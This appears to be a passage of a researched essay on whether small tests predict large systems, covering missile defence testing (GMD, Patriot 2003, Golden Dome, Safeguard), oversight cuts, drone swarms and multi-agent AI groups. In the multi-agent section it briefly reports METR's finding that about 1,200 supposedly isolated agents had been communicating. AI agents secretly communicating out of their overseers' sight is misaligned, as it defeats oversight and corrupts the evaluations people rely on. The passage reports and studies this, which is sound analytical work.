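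These are good engineering reasons. If testers change one thing at a time, they are more likely to find out why a test failed. The blocked cooling line and the stuck kill vehicle would have ruined those two tests whatever decoys the target carried, so a more realistic attack would have cost more and the engineers would have learned little from it. Gronlund and colleagues accepted that repetition might be justified so early in the programme. They objected more strongly to the low speed and the precise aiming information, which made even the collision unrealistic. They pointed out that the agency could have used a faster rocket, such as the one that launched the target.

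Testing in steps misleads people when they treat an early step as the last one. After the hit in July 2001, Trent Lott, then the Republican leader in the Senate, said, "They hit a bullet with a bullet, and it does work." Gronlund and colleagues thought 2008 was the earliest the United States could make a well-informed decision to deploy the system, but the Pentagon declared it operational in 2004.

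More than twenty years later, the official testers have a similar complaint. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of the annual report published in March 2026, says the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a particular new capability rather than to resemble combat. The tests have included too little variety in decoys, jamming, debris, the number of attacking missiles and the number of defence systems working together. Since 2021, DOT&E has warned that adversaries develop missiles faster than the agency develops targets to represent them.

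DOT&E concludes that GMD has shown it can defend the United States against a "small number" of long-range missiles with simple countermeasures, if all the supporting sensors are available. This may be enough against an attacker with few missiles and poor decoys, but the attacker decides whether the countermeasures will be simple. DOT&E lists no live GMD interception among its tests for fiscal year 2025. In June 2025, a new radar tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile, and GMD simulated the shot.

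Testers can partly compensate for their failure to foresee every threat. Gronlund and colleagues proposed tests in which the defence does not know everything about the target beforehand. DOT&E recommends "parametric" targets, whose features testers can vary systematically to represent many possible threats. A defence that copes with a wide range of shapes, temperatures and movements gives an enemy fewer weaknesses to find, although features that nobody thought to vary remain untested.

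Combat also provides evidence. American ships and ground-based interceptors helped defend Israel against Iranian missiles, and the Missile Defense Agency studied how its systems performed in real events. DOT&E calls this work highly valuable, partly because it identified features that the agency should add to its tests. These fights were against shorter-range missiles, so we can learn little about GMD from them. DOT&E also has no access to the Army's data on how Patriot, a shorter-range defence against aircraft and missiles, has performed in Ukraine.

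### Patriot in 2003

Battle can differ from tests in ways the enemy did not plan. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. But Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, one American and one British, killing three crew members, Fox News reported. In another incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

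The Defense Science Board pointed out how many chances there had been for such a mistake. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and about 60 Patriot fire units, the groups of radars and launchers that fight together, were in the region. If every unit had observed every flight, that would make

41,000 × 60 = 2,460,000 encounters.

With an error rate of one in a million, the coalition should have expected 2.46 mistaken shootings on average. The chance of at least one would have been 1 − e^(−2.46), or 91 per cent.

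The true number of encounters must have been lower, because no battery could observe every flight. If each battery observed one flight in ten, there were 246,000 encounters, and two shootings give an error rate of about eight in a million. At that rate, an exercise with two batteries and 500 flights, which would provide at most 1,000 encounters, would have less than a 1 per cent chance of producing a shooting. To have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding any shootings in 246,000 encounters, the Army would have needed an error rate below about one in 2.3 million. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would have required about seven million encounters without an error.

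These calculations wrongly treat the encounters as independent. Aircraft often fly home by the same route past the same batteries, so a condition that causes an error in a Patriot computer once may soon do so again.

The mix of targets also mattered. Patriot's designers prepared it for heavy missile attacks, in which people would have little time to intervene. It ran largely automatically, and the Army trained its operators to trust the software. But in Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

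An operator who learns to trust a computer's alarms in a test can be wrong to trust them in a war, even if the computer has not changed, because aircraft may outnumber missiles by far more in the war. Suppose, for illustration, that a computer correctly identifies 99 per cent of missiles and misidentifies one aircraft in a thousand as a missile. In a test with equal numbers of each, 99.9 per cent of its alarms will be correct. In a war with 4,500 aircraft for every missile, fewer than one in five will be correct.

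Small tests had given some warning. The Defense Science Board found that the radio system aircraft used to identify themselves as friendly had "performed very poorly", and that many training exercises had already shown this. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the determination to fix the system. In this part of the case, the Pentagon's response to its tests was more at fault than the tests themselves.

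The case also poses a problem for the Eastport Study Group's view that weapons should be able to fight without information from elsewhere. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with poor links to the aircraft and ships that might have helped identify what it had detected. A battery on its own could still shoot down missiles, as the Eastport group would have predicted, but it was less reliable at holding fire when it should. The Board recommended more control by operators, which would help when many friendly aircraft were flying but could slow the response to a heavy missile attack.

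### Golden Dome's first tests

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defence of the United States against missiles from every kind of adversary, including the largest powers. The order led to the Golden Dome programme, whose initial goals are now more modest. According to Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that the programme would give priority to defending against an attack by a "rogue nation" and a "decapitation" attack, meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, will mostly connect existing weapons and sensors. The second, due by 2035, will add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

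A system meant to stop only small attacks is easier to test, because a test range can imitate an attack by a few missiles more closely than one by thousands. But a small attack could still be complex, because a major power could attempt a decapitation attack using excellent decoys.

The programme had held its first two large tests by August 2026, including one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to Aerospace America (2026), Guetlein told reporters that he had set the challenge in January and that several agencies had started from nothing and met it in under six months. He called the result the country's most complex integrated missile-defence test to date, but did not identify the equipment used.

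His deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) that the tests were meant to validate software and new "sensor-to-shooter linkages", which carry a track from a radar or satellite to the weapon that will use it. This was a sensible place to start, because tests of single components cannot show whether those connections work, and the record of earlier networks suggests that problems often begin there.

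Guetlein said the tests had shown that the command system, sensors and weapons would be "effective against the threats as they are currently designed". That is a large conclusion to draw from two tests, and other countries have until at least 2028 to change their designs. White Sands is an inland range far too short for the full flight of an intercontinental missile, so the June test must have used shorter-range or simulated targets. Guetlein called the June test "a fraction" of what the programme has to do for 2028.

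The tests could not have included the most novel part of the plan, interceptors in orbit, because nobody has flown them yet. Twelve companies are competing to build them and must pass four "gates":

1. Complete a design and test its components on the ground.
2. Build an interceptor that can go into space.
3. Show that it works there.
4. Show that it works as part of Golden Dome.

All twelve had passed the first gate by August 2026, though not all had to demonstrate the same things. Flight tests will begin in 2027. Only the last gate tests the interceptor together with the rest of the shield, and Guetlein plans to decide after that gate whether to buy any interceptors. His description of the gates does not mention a large attack or an opponent who chooses the targets.

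Gibson has said that the design is based on "disaggregation", which sounds like the Eastport panel's advice to spread the defence over many separate parts. But in the same sentence he spoke of "the ability to connect things differently". Guetlein has called the command system, which nine companies are helping to develop, Golden Dome's "secret sauce". If the shield's advantage comes from its connections, it is not loosely coupled in the panel's sense, even if its parts are far apart. Engineers could infer its performance from separate tests only if each part could fight well without the network. A good test would cut the connections to see whether each part can.

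Artificial intelligence will help make these connections useful. Guetlein's office has set up a data system called ApexR to gather information from the sensors, interpret it with AI and supply it during operations. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior commanders also see a key role for AI in command and control. A machine-learning model may recognise patterns that programmers could not describe, but it has to learn from examples. If its developers train it on data from tests and simulations, an enemy's unfamiliar decoy will be missing from both the training and the tests, so a good test score will not show whether the model can recognise that decoy.

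Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* (2026) reported that the command system may also be used by American forces overseas. It could then operate in the kind of crowded skies where Patriot made errors, so its owners would need to test it again in those conditions.

Gibson promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the following year if Congress provided the money. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the programme was still relying on fiscal year 2026 funds, although its deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing.

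### Who checks the tests

Parnas warned that people who stage an attack on their own system will probably make the same guesses as its designers. One remedy is to have somebody else judge the tests. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to do this for major weapons. The office approves test plans and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the cuts could save more than $300 million a year. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, reported another motive, citing several anonymous sources. They said senior leaders were frustrated by the office's decision to put Golden Dome on the list of programmes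 whose testing it oversees. The sources described this as the last provocation after long-standing tensions with the armed services.

CNN similarly reported that the office circulated a memo at the end of April adding Golden Dome to the list. Days later, the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, asked the office for a meeting. Musk's company SpaceX was seeking a role in the project. The timing and the anonymous accounts make a link plausible, but they do not prove that Golden Dome caused the cuts.

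DOT&E also shortened the list of programmes it oversees. Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025) describes a letter from two Democratic lawmakers, who counted 94 of 251 programmes removed, including space and missile-defence programmes that might be connected with Golden Dome. DOT&E says it merged some entries and removed others after a review, and it counted 173 systems under its oversight at the end of September 2025.

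*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's work but reduced its capacity to supervise tests. The remaining staff had more programmes to follow, sometimes in fields they did not know well. They told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. A halt to one support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

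DOT&E's supervision of missile defence was already thin before the cuts. It listed 22 test events for fiscal year 2025, and its staff observed five of them: three of the 14 up to the end of May, and two of the eight after that. Both of the later events they observed were computer simulations, and they did not observe the simulated homeland interception in June.

The office still has its legal duties, and Amy Henninger has been its director since March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. In June 2026 the office was reviewing its staffing and workload in response to questions from Congress. Its website's link to the current oversight list, DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026), now works only for people with a military access card, so the public cannot use it to check whether Golden Dome is still on the list.

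## Drone swarms and groups of AI agents

The satellites in a missile shield mostly react to the enemy's missiles. The drones in a swarm and the AI agents in a group also react to one another, and they choose their own actions. This weakens premises 2 and 4 in particular. Each member's behaviour changes the conditions the others face, and a larger group can create situations that never arise in a smaller one.

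The term "emergent behaviour" is more useful when it refers only to group behaviour that tests of a single member do not show, although people often use it for any surprising result. A drone flying alone never has to dodge another drone, so a traffic jam of drones is emergent for engineers who have tested only one at a time. Whether a behaviour counts as emergent therefore depends partly on which tests the engineers have run.

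*Swarm Engineering Through Quantitative Measurement of Swarm Robotic Principles* (2019) gives a simple way to measure how much time robots in a swarm lose because of their effect on one another. It calculates the total time the swarm loses to avoiding collisions, then subtracts the time that the same number of robots would lose if they met only the walls.

### Why adding robots can reduce the work done

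When a few robots share a large area, each additional one does nearly as much work as the first. As the area fills up, the robots spend more time avoiding one another. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* describes an extreme case in which the arena is so crowded that robots sent to collect pucks bring none home.

The simulations in *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) show that adding robots past a certain density can make a swarm less accurate. Each robot samples its surroundings as it moves, and the swarm combines the samples. When two robots come close, they turn on the spot to avoid a collision, and they collect no new samples while turning.

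The researchers fitted their results with curves based on the Universal Scalability Law, a formula that engineers first used for computers sharing work. In its usual form, it gives the work done by N robots as

P(N) = kN / [1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1)],

where k is the work one robot does alone, α measures the time robots lose waiting for something they share, and β measures the time that pairs of robots cost each other. With k = 1 and invented values of 0.02 for α and 0.0005 for β, the formula gives:

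| Robots | Work done (one robot alone = 1) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 12.7 |
| 44 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 12.6 |
| 250 | 6.7 |

In this example, 250 robots do less work than ten. Small tests give little warning of this, because β has little effect when there are few robots. An engineer who left β out would predict 8.5 units of work from ten robots instead of 8.2, and random variation between trials could easily hide that difference. For 250 robots, the same engineer would predict 42 units instead of about 7.

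*Towards Swarm Calculus* (2012) reports that, for many kinds of swarm, performance rises, levels off and then falls as the swarm grows. Two sizes can therefore give the same score, as 20 and 100 robots nearly do in the table, and a good score at one size does not show whether adding robots would help or hurt. The curve also depends on the task. For example, *Effect of Swarm Density on Collective Tracking Performance* (2023) reports that when robots track a target, performance stops improving once the swarm reaches a certain size.

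The decline is not always smooth either. *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?* (2023) measured the throughput of a simulated warehouse in which automated hangers travel to a packing station. Throughput rose in proportion to the number of hangers arriving per hour when that number was low, but every run ended in a jam when it was high. At rates in between, some runs reached the maximum throughput while others with the same settings fell almost to zero. Suppose one run in ten jams at a given size. Engineers who ran ten trials would have a 35 per cent chance of seeing no jams, in which case they would conclude that the swarm was working at its best.

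Engineers can reproduce crowding by putting a few robots in a small space, but they cannot reproduce large jams this way. *Single file motion of robot swarms* (2024) found, in experiments with real robots, that both the average duration of a jam and the average number of robots in it rose sharply above a certain density. Engineers testing 20 robots would see that jams were growing but not how large they could get in a bigger swarm, because no jam could involve more than 20 robots. Proofs that cover swarms of every size do not help here unless their models include crowding.

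### How many drones have flown together

In 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a four-year programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). It aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for fighting in cities. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports six field experiments of increasing difficulty.

In the last of these, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, researchers used over 100 drones and robots, according to Overt Defense's *DARPA Runs Final Test for OFFSET Program Drone Swarm* (2021). The defence publisher Janes had reported that the contractors Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN would each try to have one operator control more than 200. Raytheon later said that one person had controlled 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones.

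The clearest shortfall was therefore in size, and simulation made up part of it. DARPA's announcement showcased the programme's achievements, but a count of vehicles is not enough to judge how well a swarm scales. Engineers would also need to know how many vehicles failed to launch, lost contact or got in one another's way at each swarm size.

Very large groups of drones usually fly at the same time without making decisions together. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones, each with its own pilot, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky. A single computer controlled the more than 10,000 drones in a 2024 display over the Chinese city of Shenzhen. Drones under joint autonomous control exchange information and divide the work among themselves. One way to test for this is to remove a drone in flight and see whether the others change their plans to cover its task.

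A Chinese test was among the largest military tests to involve some joint control. State television reported in January 2026 that one soldier had controlled more than 200 drones, though a broadcast is weak evidence of how much the drones decided for themselves. Groups of drones used in combat have been far smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian troops using software from the company Swarmer usually flew three drones together and had flown up to eight.

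Other recent tests added new abilities more than they increased the number of drones. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, November 2026) reports that uncrewed combat aircraft flew in formation for the first time using Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy program, and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports that a US Army live-fire demonstration in Germany included coordinated drone strikes. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* describes flight trials of a system that lets drones work together under one operator.

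Even for a real swarm, the number of vehicles alone can mislead. *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm* (Hively, 2026) reported a world record set with 116 underwater drones. A record like this shows that a team can operate many vehicles at once, but not how well the vehicles would share out a task if some of them stopped working.

The evidence for predicting how 250 drones will fight is therefore limited to combat experience with groups of eight or fewer, and tests with one or two hundred in conditions that the testers chose. Extending the combat results to a large swarm would rely heavily on premise 4, which is least reliable at that scale because robots interfere with one another.

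### Groups with preferences their members lack

Language-model agents respond to one another's choices. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether this could give a group a preference that its members lacked. Each group had 24 copies of the same model. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if the names they chose matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents could remember their last five meetings, but nobody told them that they belonged to a group.

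The groups came to agree on a single name. When the only options were Q and M, the agents had no detectable preference in their first meeting, but the groups favoured M. One model, Llama 3.1, chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in its first meeting, 48.7 per cent in its second and 56.3 per cent in its third.

The researchers traced this change to how the model used its memory. Suppose an agent chose Q when its partner chose M, then switched to M when its next partner chose Q. In its third meeting, it would choose Q 45 per cent of the time. If it treated the two letters alike, it would choose M 45 per cent of the time when the letters were swapped, but it chose M 85 per cent of the time. Differences like this made M more common, so more agents succeeded with M and then kept using it.

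An engineer who tested these agents one at a time, by asking each to choose between Q and M, would have found no bias. That test covers only agents with an empty memory, whereas agents in the group made almost every choice with something already in memory, so the test left out most of the group's operational profile.

A few agents that always used the other name could also make the whole group switch to it. When Flint Ashery and colleagues added such agents, the share needed to convert the group ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. The lowest share was in groups of 48, where 2 per cent is a single agent. Testing that agent alone would show only that it always gives the same answer, not that it could convert the group.

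Group size also matters. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that larger groups were more consistent because lucky early matches had less influence. With one model and one pair of words, 63 per cent of small groups and all of the largest groups settled on the favoured word. With another pair, Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay", a reversal that a test with five agents would not have shown. For one combination of model and words, size still made a difference at around 10,000 agents.

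### How large a team should be

Developers usually group agents to get more work done, so they also need to know whether a team will do better than one agent. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in controlled tests of 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave single agents the same computing budget as teams. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In others, the agents debated as equals, worked under a coordinator, or did both.

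Whether teamwork helped depended on the task. In financial analysis, working under a coordinator raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent. In planning tasks from the game Minecraft, splitting the work between separate agents lowered it from 57 to 17 per cent. Financial analysis can be divided, since one agent can study a company's official filings while another reads the news, but each step in the Minecraft tasks depends on the one before. On average over all the tasks, teams did almost exactly as well as single agents.

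A single agent's score still helped predict how a team would perform. Teams tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where one agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues combined this score with other measurements, such as the number of tools a task required and how much the agents communicated, in a formula. It picked the best structure in 87 per cent of cases not used to develop it, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice, but accounted for only 37 per cent of the variation in success rates. A developer could use the formula to decide how to organise a team, but would still have to test the team to find out how often it succeeded.

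Those teams had no more than nine agents. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to 100 on long tasks, such as speeding up a program or writing a formal proof. Software scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. The agents in a team could read and write notes in a shared forum. On all four tasks where the researchers tried very large teams, the score rose at first but was lower with 100 agents than with 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by between 8 and 30 per cent. The drop resembles traffic jams among robots, although these agents shared no physical space. One plausible cause is that large groups settle on one approach and stop exploring others.

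Coordination also takes time and money. Kim and colleagues found that the number of exchanges grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than tripled the exchanges. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. Testing only teams of four and eight would have suggested that bigger teams were more efficient.

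Adding an agent can also change how a system fails without changing how often it succeeds. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) compared systems of one, two and three agents on 15 tests of operating a microscope. Systems with one and two agents had similar pass rates, but the two-agent systems more often exceeded their limits on time or number of actions, while single agents more often finished the task in a way the test did not accept. These failures could have very different consequences in a weapon, so engineers cannot assume that a team is as safe as a single agent with the same score.

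### What goes wrong between agents

Researchers have also classified the mistakes in records of failed teamwork between AI agents. The best-known catalogue appeared in 2025. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version, in which human experts examined five software frameworks on 150 tasks and identified 14 types of failure. The catalogue later grew to over 1,600 records from seven frameworks, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). Its three main groups are faults in system design, agents working at cross purposes, and failures to check the result.

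Tests of one agent could reveal some of these problems, because an agent that ignores its instructions or forgets what it has already done will often do so when it works alone. But misunderstandings between agents can only appear in tests of two or more. Kim and colleagues recorded coordination failure rates of 1.8 per cent in teams with a coordinator, 3.2 per cent in teams of equals and 12.4 per cent in teams that combined the two structures. Agents that worked separately had no such failures because they exchanged no messages.

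A catalogue of failures is useful for designing tests, but it does not show how likely each failure is. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. The same misunderstandings may occur in discussions that reach the right answer, and without counting those cases, nobody can calculate how often each misunderstanding leads to failure.

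*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that updating a single agent can fundamentally change how the whole group behaves. Testing the updated agent alone would not be enough, because the other agents respond to what it does.

Agents may also interact when their owners believe they cannot. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating. Counting their results as 1,200 independent trials would have overstated the evidence. If the correlation between any two results were even 0.01, all 1,200 would provide only as much evidence as about 92 independent trials.

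### When tests of one agent predict the group

Some group results are easy to predict. If agents really do work separately and a program keeps the best answer, the result depends only on how much one agent's scores vary. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N attempts is then

μ + σa_N,

where a_N is the expected highest value among N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100.

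In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, sorting the points of a network into classes, a single agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. The formula predicts an average of 70.3 for the best of ten agents, and the measured average was 69.1. The formula works here because the agents do not affect one another and the scoring program can identify the best answer. It does badly when scores are far from normally distributed. On a task about placing advertisements, a long tail of failed runs widened the spread, so the formula greatly overestimated the best score among 100 agents.

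The formula also cannot predict what the agents will do together, so somebody had to run them in teams to find out. On the network task, teams of ten that shared notes averaged 79.0 points, about ten more than the best of ten separate agents.

Discussion does not always bring such a gain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of agents that communicate. Such studies often compare a team's many attempts with a single attempt by one agent. In one set of 14 comparisons, single attempts were right 67.0 per cent of the time on average and debating teams 71.5 per cent. But a majority vote of the debaters' five separate opening answers was right 74.7 per cent of the time, so the debate itself had made the results worse.

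A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with the wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a proportion p of the agents are right, the proportion changes by

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative when p is greater than a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 75 per cent. A group that starts with half its members right improves to 60 per cent after one round, while a group that starts at 90 per cent drops to 84. The model assumes that a and b stay the same however many of the others are right, which is unlikely to be exactly true of real agents.

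Discussion can help agents use the information they have, but it can add to that information only when some agents know things that others don't. Suppose three drones each have a sensor that reads 0 or 1, and the right action depends on whether the total is odd. One or two readings give no clue to the answer, so the drones can succeed only if all three readings reach the drone that makes the decision. Testing a single drone cannot show whether that will happen.

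Single-agent tests may also predict how many tasks a team will eventually complete, but not how many it will complete by a deadline. In *RoboTeam* (2026), AI agents controlled groups of robot arms. With plenty of time, a single agent and three kinds of agent team each completed between 27 and 29 tasks. Within six hours, the teams completed 22 or 23, but the single agent completed only 14. A defence system usually has a deadline, so the six-hour comparison would matter more.

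The most encouraging results for testing agents singly come from groups whose members do influence one another. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They told one agent at a time what all the others currently supported and asked it to choose a side. For almost every model and pair, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the curve

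P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here m runs from −1, when everyone supports the second opinion, to +1, when everyone supports the first. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures the agent's own bias.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, each agent clearly prefers the first opinion, choosing it 69 per cent of the time. But if nearly everyone starts out supporting the second opinion, few agents switch, and the group settles with only about 6 per cent supporting the first. The group can stay in this state for a long time despite each agent's preference for the first opinion.

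An engineer could give one agent a series of invented vote counts, measure β and h, and calculate whether a group could get stuck. Asking each agent for its opinion in isolation would not lead the engineer to expect this. De Marzo and colleagues checked such predictions with 20 randomly chosen pairs of opinions for each model, and the calculated boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed stuck from those that recovered. The theory also explained why temporary pressure sometimes had a permanent effect. In one case, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of a group of 50, which kept its new opinion after they left, while on another question even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

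Flint and colleagues went further and recorded one agent's probability of choosing each word for every memory it could have. Simulations that used only this table closely matched groups of real language models, which is how the researchers could study 10,000 agents. For very large groups, they could replace the simulation with an equation. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼP_k(i, j),

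where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Chance matters less as a group grows, so the largest groups were the easiest to predict.

The groups' biases were therefore emergent for someone who had tested only an agent's first choice, but not for someone who had tested every memory. Testing every memory is possible only in a very simple setting. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have 1,365 different memories, but with ten words it can have about ten billion. Agents that read free text or camera images have far more possible inputs. To predict how a group of them will behave, engineers would have to find a simple quantity, like the size of the majority, that captures how the other agents affect each one.

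## Simulation, staged fielding and the case for trust

Researchers could predict how 10,000 AI agents would choose between two words because they had measured everything that one agent might do. Nobody can measure the parts of a missile shield that completely, so engineers need other ways to learn how the full system will behave when they have only tested it on a small scale. They can simulate the whole system, feed simulated attacks to the real one, or put it into service gradually.

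### How engineers evaluated Safeguard

The developers of Safeguard, a 1970s missile defence system, judged its performance mainly by simulation and used live tests to check the simulations. *SAFEGUARD System Evaluation*, a chapter in their history of the project, describes their method.

The live tests took place at Meck Island in Kwajalein Atoll, where Safeguard's interceptors engaged real missiles. They provided good data on tracking and on the interceptors, but they could not show how the whole defence would perform, for four reasons:

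- The range could not launch enough targets to put the defence under strain.
- There were no nuclear explosions, so engineers could not test how well the software kept Safeguard's own warheads from blinding its radars.
- Meck had only one of Safeguard's two kinds of radar, and its software left out battle planning.
- Each test cost so much that engineers could run only a few.

A software centre in Madison, New Jersey, filled some of these gaps. A device called the System Exerciser fed simulated heavy attacks, including nuclear effects, to the data-processing systems for both radars. Engineers later repeated these tests at the operational sites.

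A detailed simulation modelled a single Sprint, Safeguard's short-range interceptor, steering towards a single warhead. Engineers corrected this simulation using data from Meck, then used its results to write a much simpler formula for how far a Sprint would miss its target. They put this formula into a simulation of a whole battle.

Live data therefore supported the model of one interceptor against one warhead, but not the model of a mass attack. The engineers even used the battle simulation to set the standards for the software's final integration tests. Software that passed had behaved as one model predicted during a simulated attack generated by another. This is a good way to find programming errors, but it is no evidence that a real attack would resemble either model.

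Computing time and memory were also constraints, so the simulation for the long-range radar left out the radar's signal processor. This made it inaccurate when objects were too close together for the radar to separate, which would happen far more often in a mass attack than in a test with one or two missiles. The engineers had to run a more detailed model alongside it.

Bell Laboratories' *Management and Overall Approach*, which draws lessons from the project, sums up the method as "plan, simulate, test", repeated many times. Whenever the developers ran into trouble, they found that more or better simulation would have prevented or reduced it. But the live tests provided facts needed for the simulations, such as how a missile's discarded fuel tank breaks up. The developers regretted not building an early prototype of the long-range radar, because they did not find mistakes in its software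 requirements until the last phase. They concluded that no large project should go ahead without the time and money to build and test a complete prototype.

### Why a model can fit the tests and be wrong at full size

A small test can correct a model only where an error would show up in a small test. If engineers measure a quantity such as message delay to within a fraction ε in a group of n drones, they cannot rule out an unknown effect of that size. If the effect comes from interactions between pairs of drones, each drone suffers more of it as the group grows. In a group of N drones, the error could be as large as

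ε × N/n.

A model that fits a ten-drone test to within 5 per cent could therefore be wrong by 50 per cent for 100 drones and by 500 per cent for 1,000. To reduce the error for 1,000 drones to 10 per cent, engineers would have to measure the ten drones to within 0.1 per cent, which random variation between flights would usually make impossible. If the effect requires three drones to interact at once, the ratio N/n is squared, and the delay with 1,000 drones could be about 500 times the prediction. These estimates also assume that the effect grows smoothly, but a computer that halts at its five-hundredth track shows no error until then.

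The Pentagon declared its homeland missile defence system operational in 2004. The Defense Science Board's *Missile Defense Phase III Modeling and Simulation* (2004) called simulation the only way to test the integrated system. It found that the models of individual elements, such as one type of interceptor, were largely adequate. But separate organisations had developed these models for their own purposes, in some cases more than a decade earlier, and they did not fit together well. It judged the way the system-level models represented the elements "not adequate to provide confidence in model outputs".

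The Board also found that nobody was simulating, or planning to simulate, how battle management would join the elements together. Another "glaring" gap was in simulating how the system would tell warheads from decoys. The models were therefore weakest on the interactions between parts and on the enemy's choices, and component tests also reveal least about these. Because flight tests could check so little, the Board wanted more simulations in which real equipment responds to simulated surroundings.

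The SDI office had intended to run tests like these, combining simulation with prototype hardware and software and with human operators, before the president was due to decide in 1993 whether to deploy a first shield. GAO's *Stable Design and Adequate Testing Must Precede Decision to Deploy* (1990) reports that officials no longer planned to run them in time. The office had also just added Brilliant Pebbles, the proposal for thousands of small interceptor satellites, so much of its testing had been on an earlier design. The law barred the government from deploying any part of the shield unless the president certified to Congress that it could fulfil its mission. GAO doubted that the office could support an informed decision to deploy, and advised Congress not to fund full-scale development until integrated tests had shown that the system worked.

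The Eastport Study Group had expected simulation to substitute "largely (but not completely)" for traditional testing, as long as engineers simulated with unprecedented thoroughness. It wanted several simulation centres, so that comparing their results would reveal mistakes. But it also recommended that the simulators use the same models, so that they would give similar results for similar attacks. This would make the comparison easier but much less useful, because it could reveal a programming error in one simulator but not a wrong assumption about decoys shared by all of them.

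### Feeding a simulated attack to the real system

The Eastport panel's in-line tests would feed simulated data to real satellites, whose computers and radio links would have to handle it. Engineers would also simulate the weapons' effects. The tests can include the full number of satellites and targets, so they are the closest that engineers can get to a full-scale test of battle management. They could reveal a computer that halts at its five-hundredth track, or radio links that jam when forty battle groups report at once.

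However, the simulated data bypass the part of the sensor that observes the sky, so the sensor appears to work perfectly even if a real decoy would fool it. No weapon flies either, so the test would not have revealed the vibrating thrusters in the American kill vehicle.

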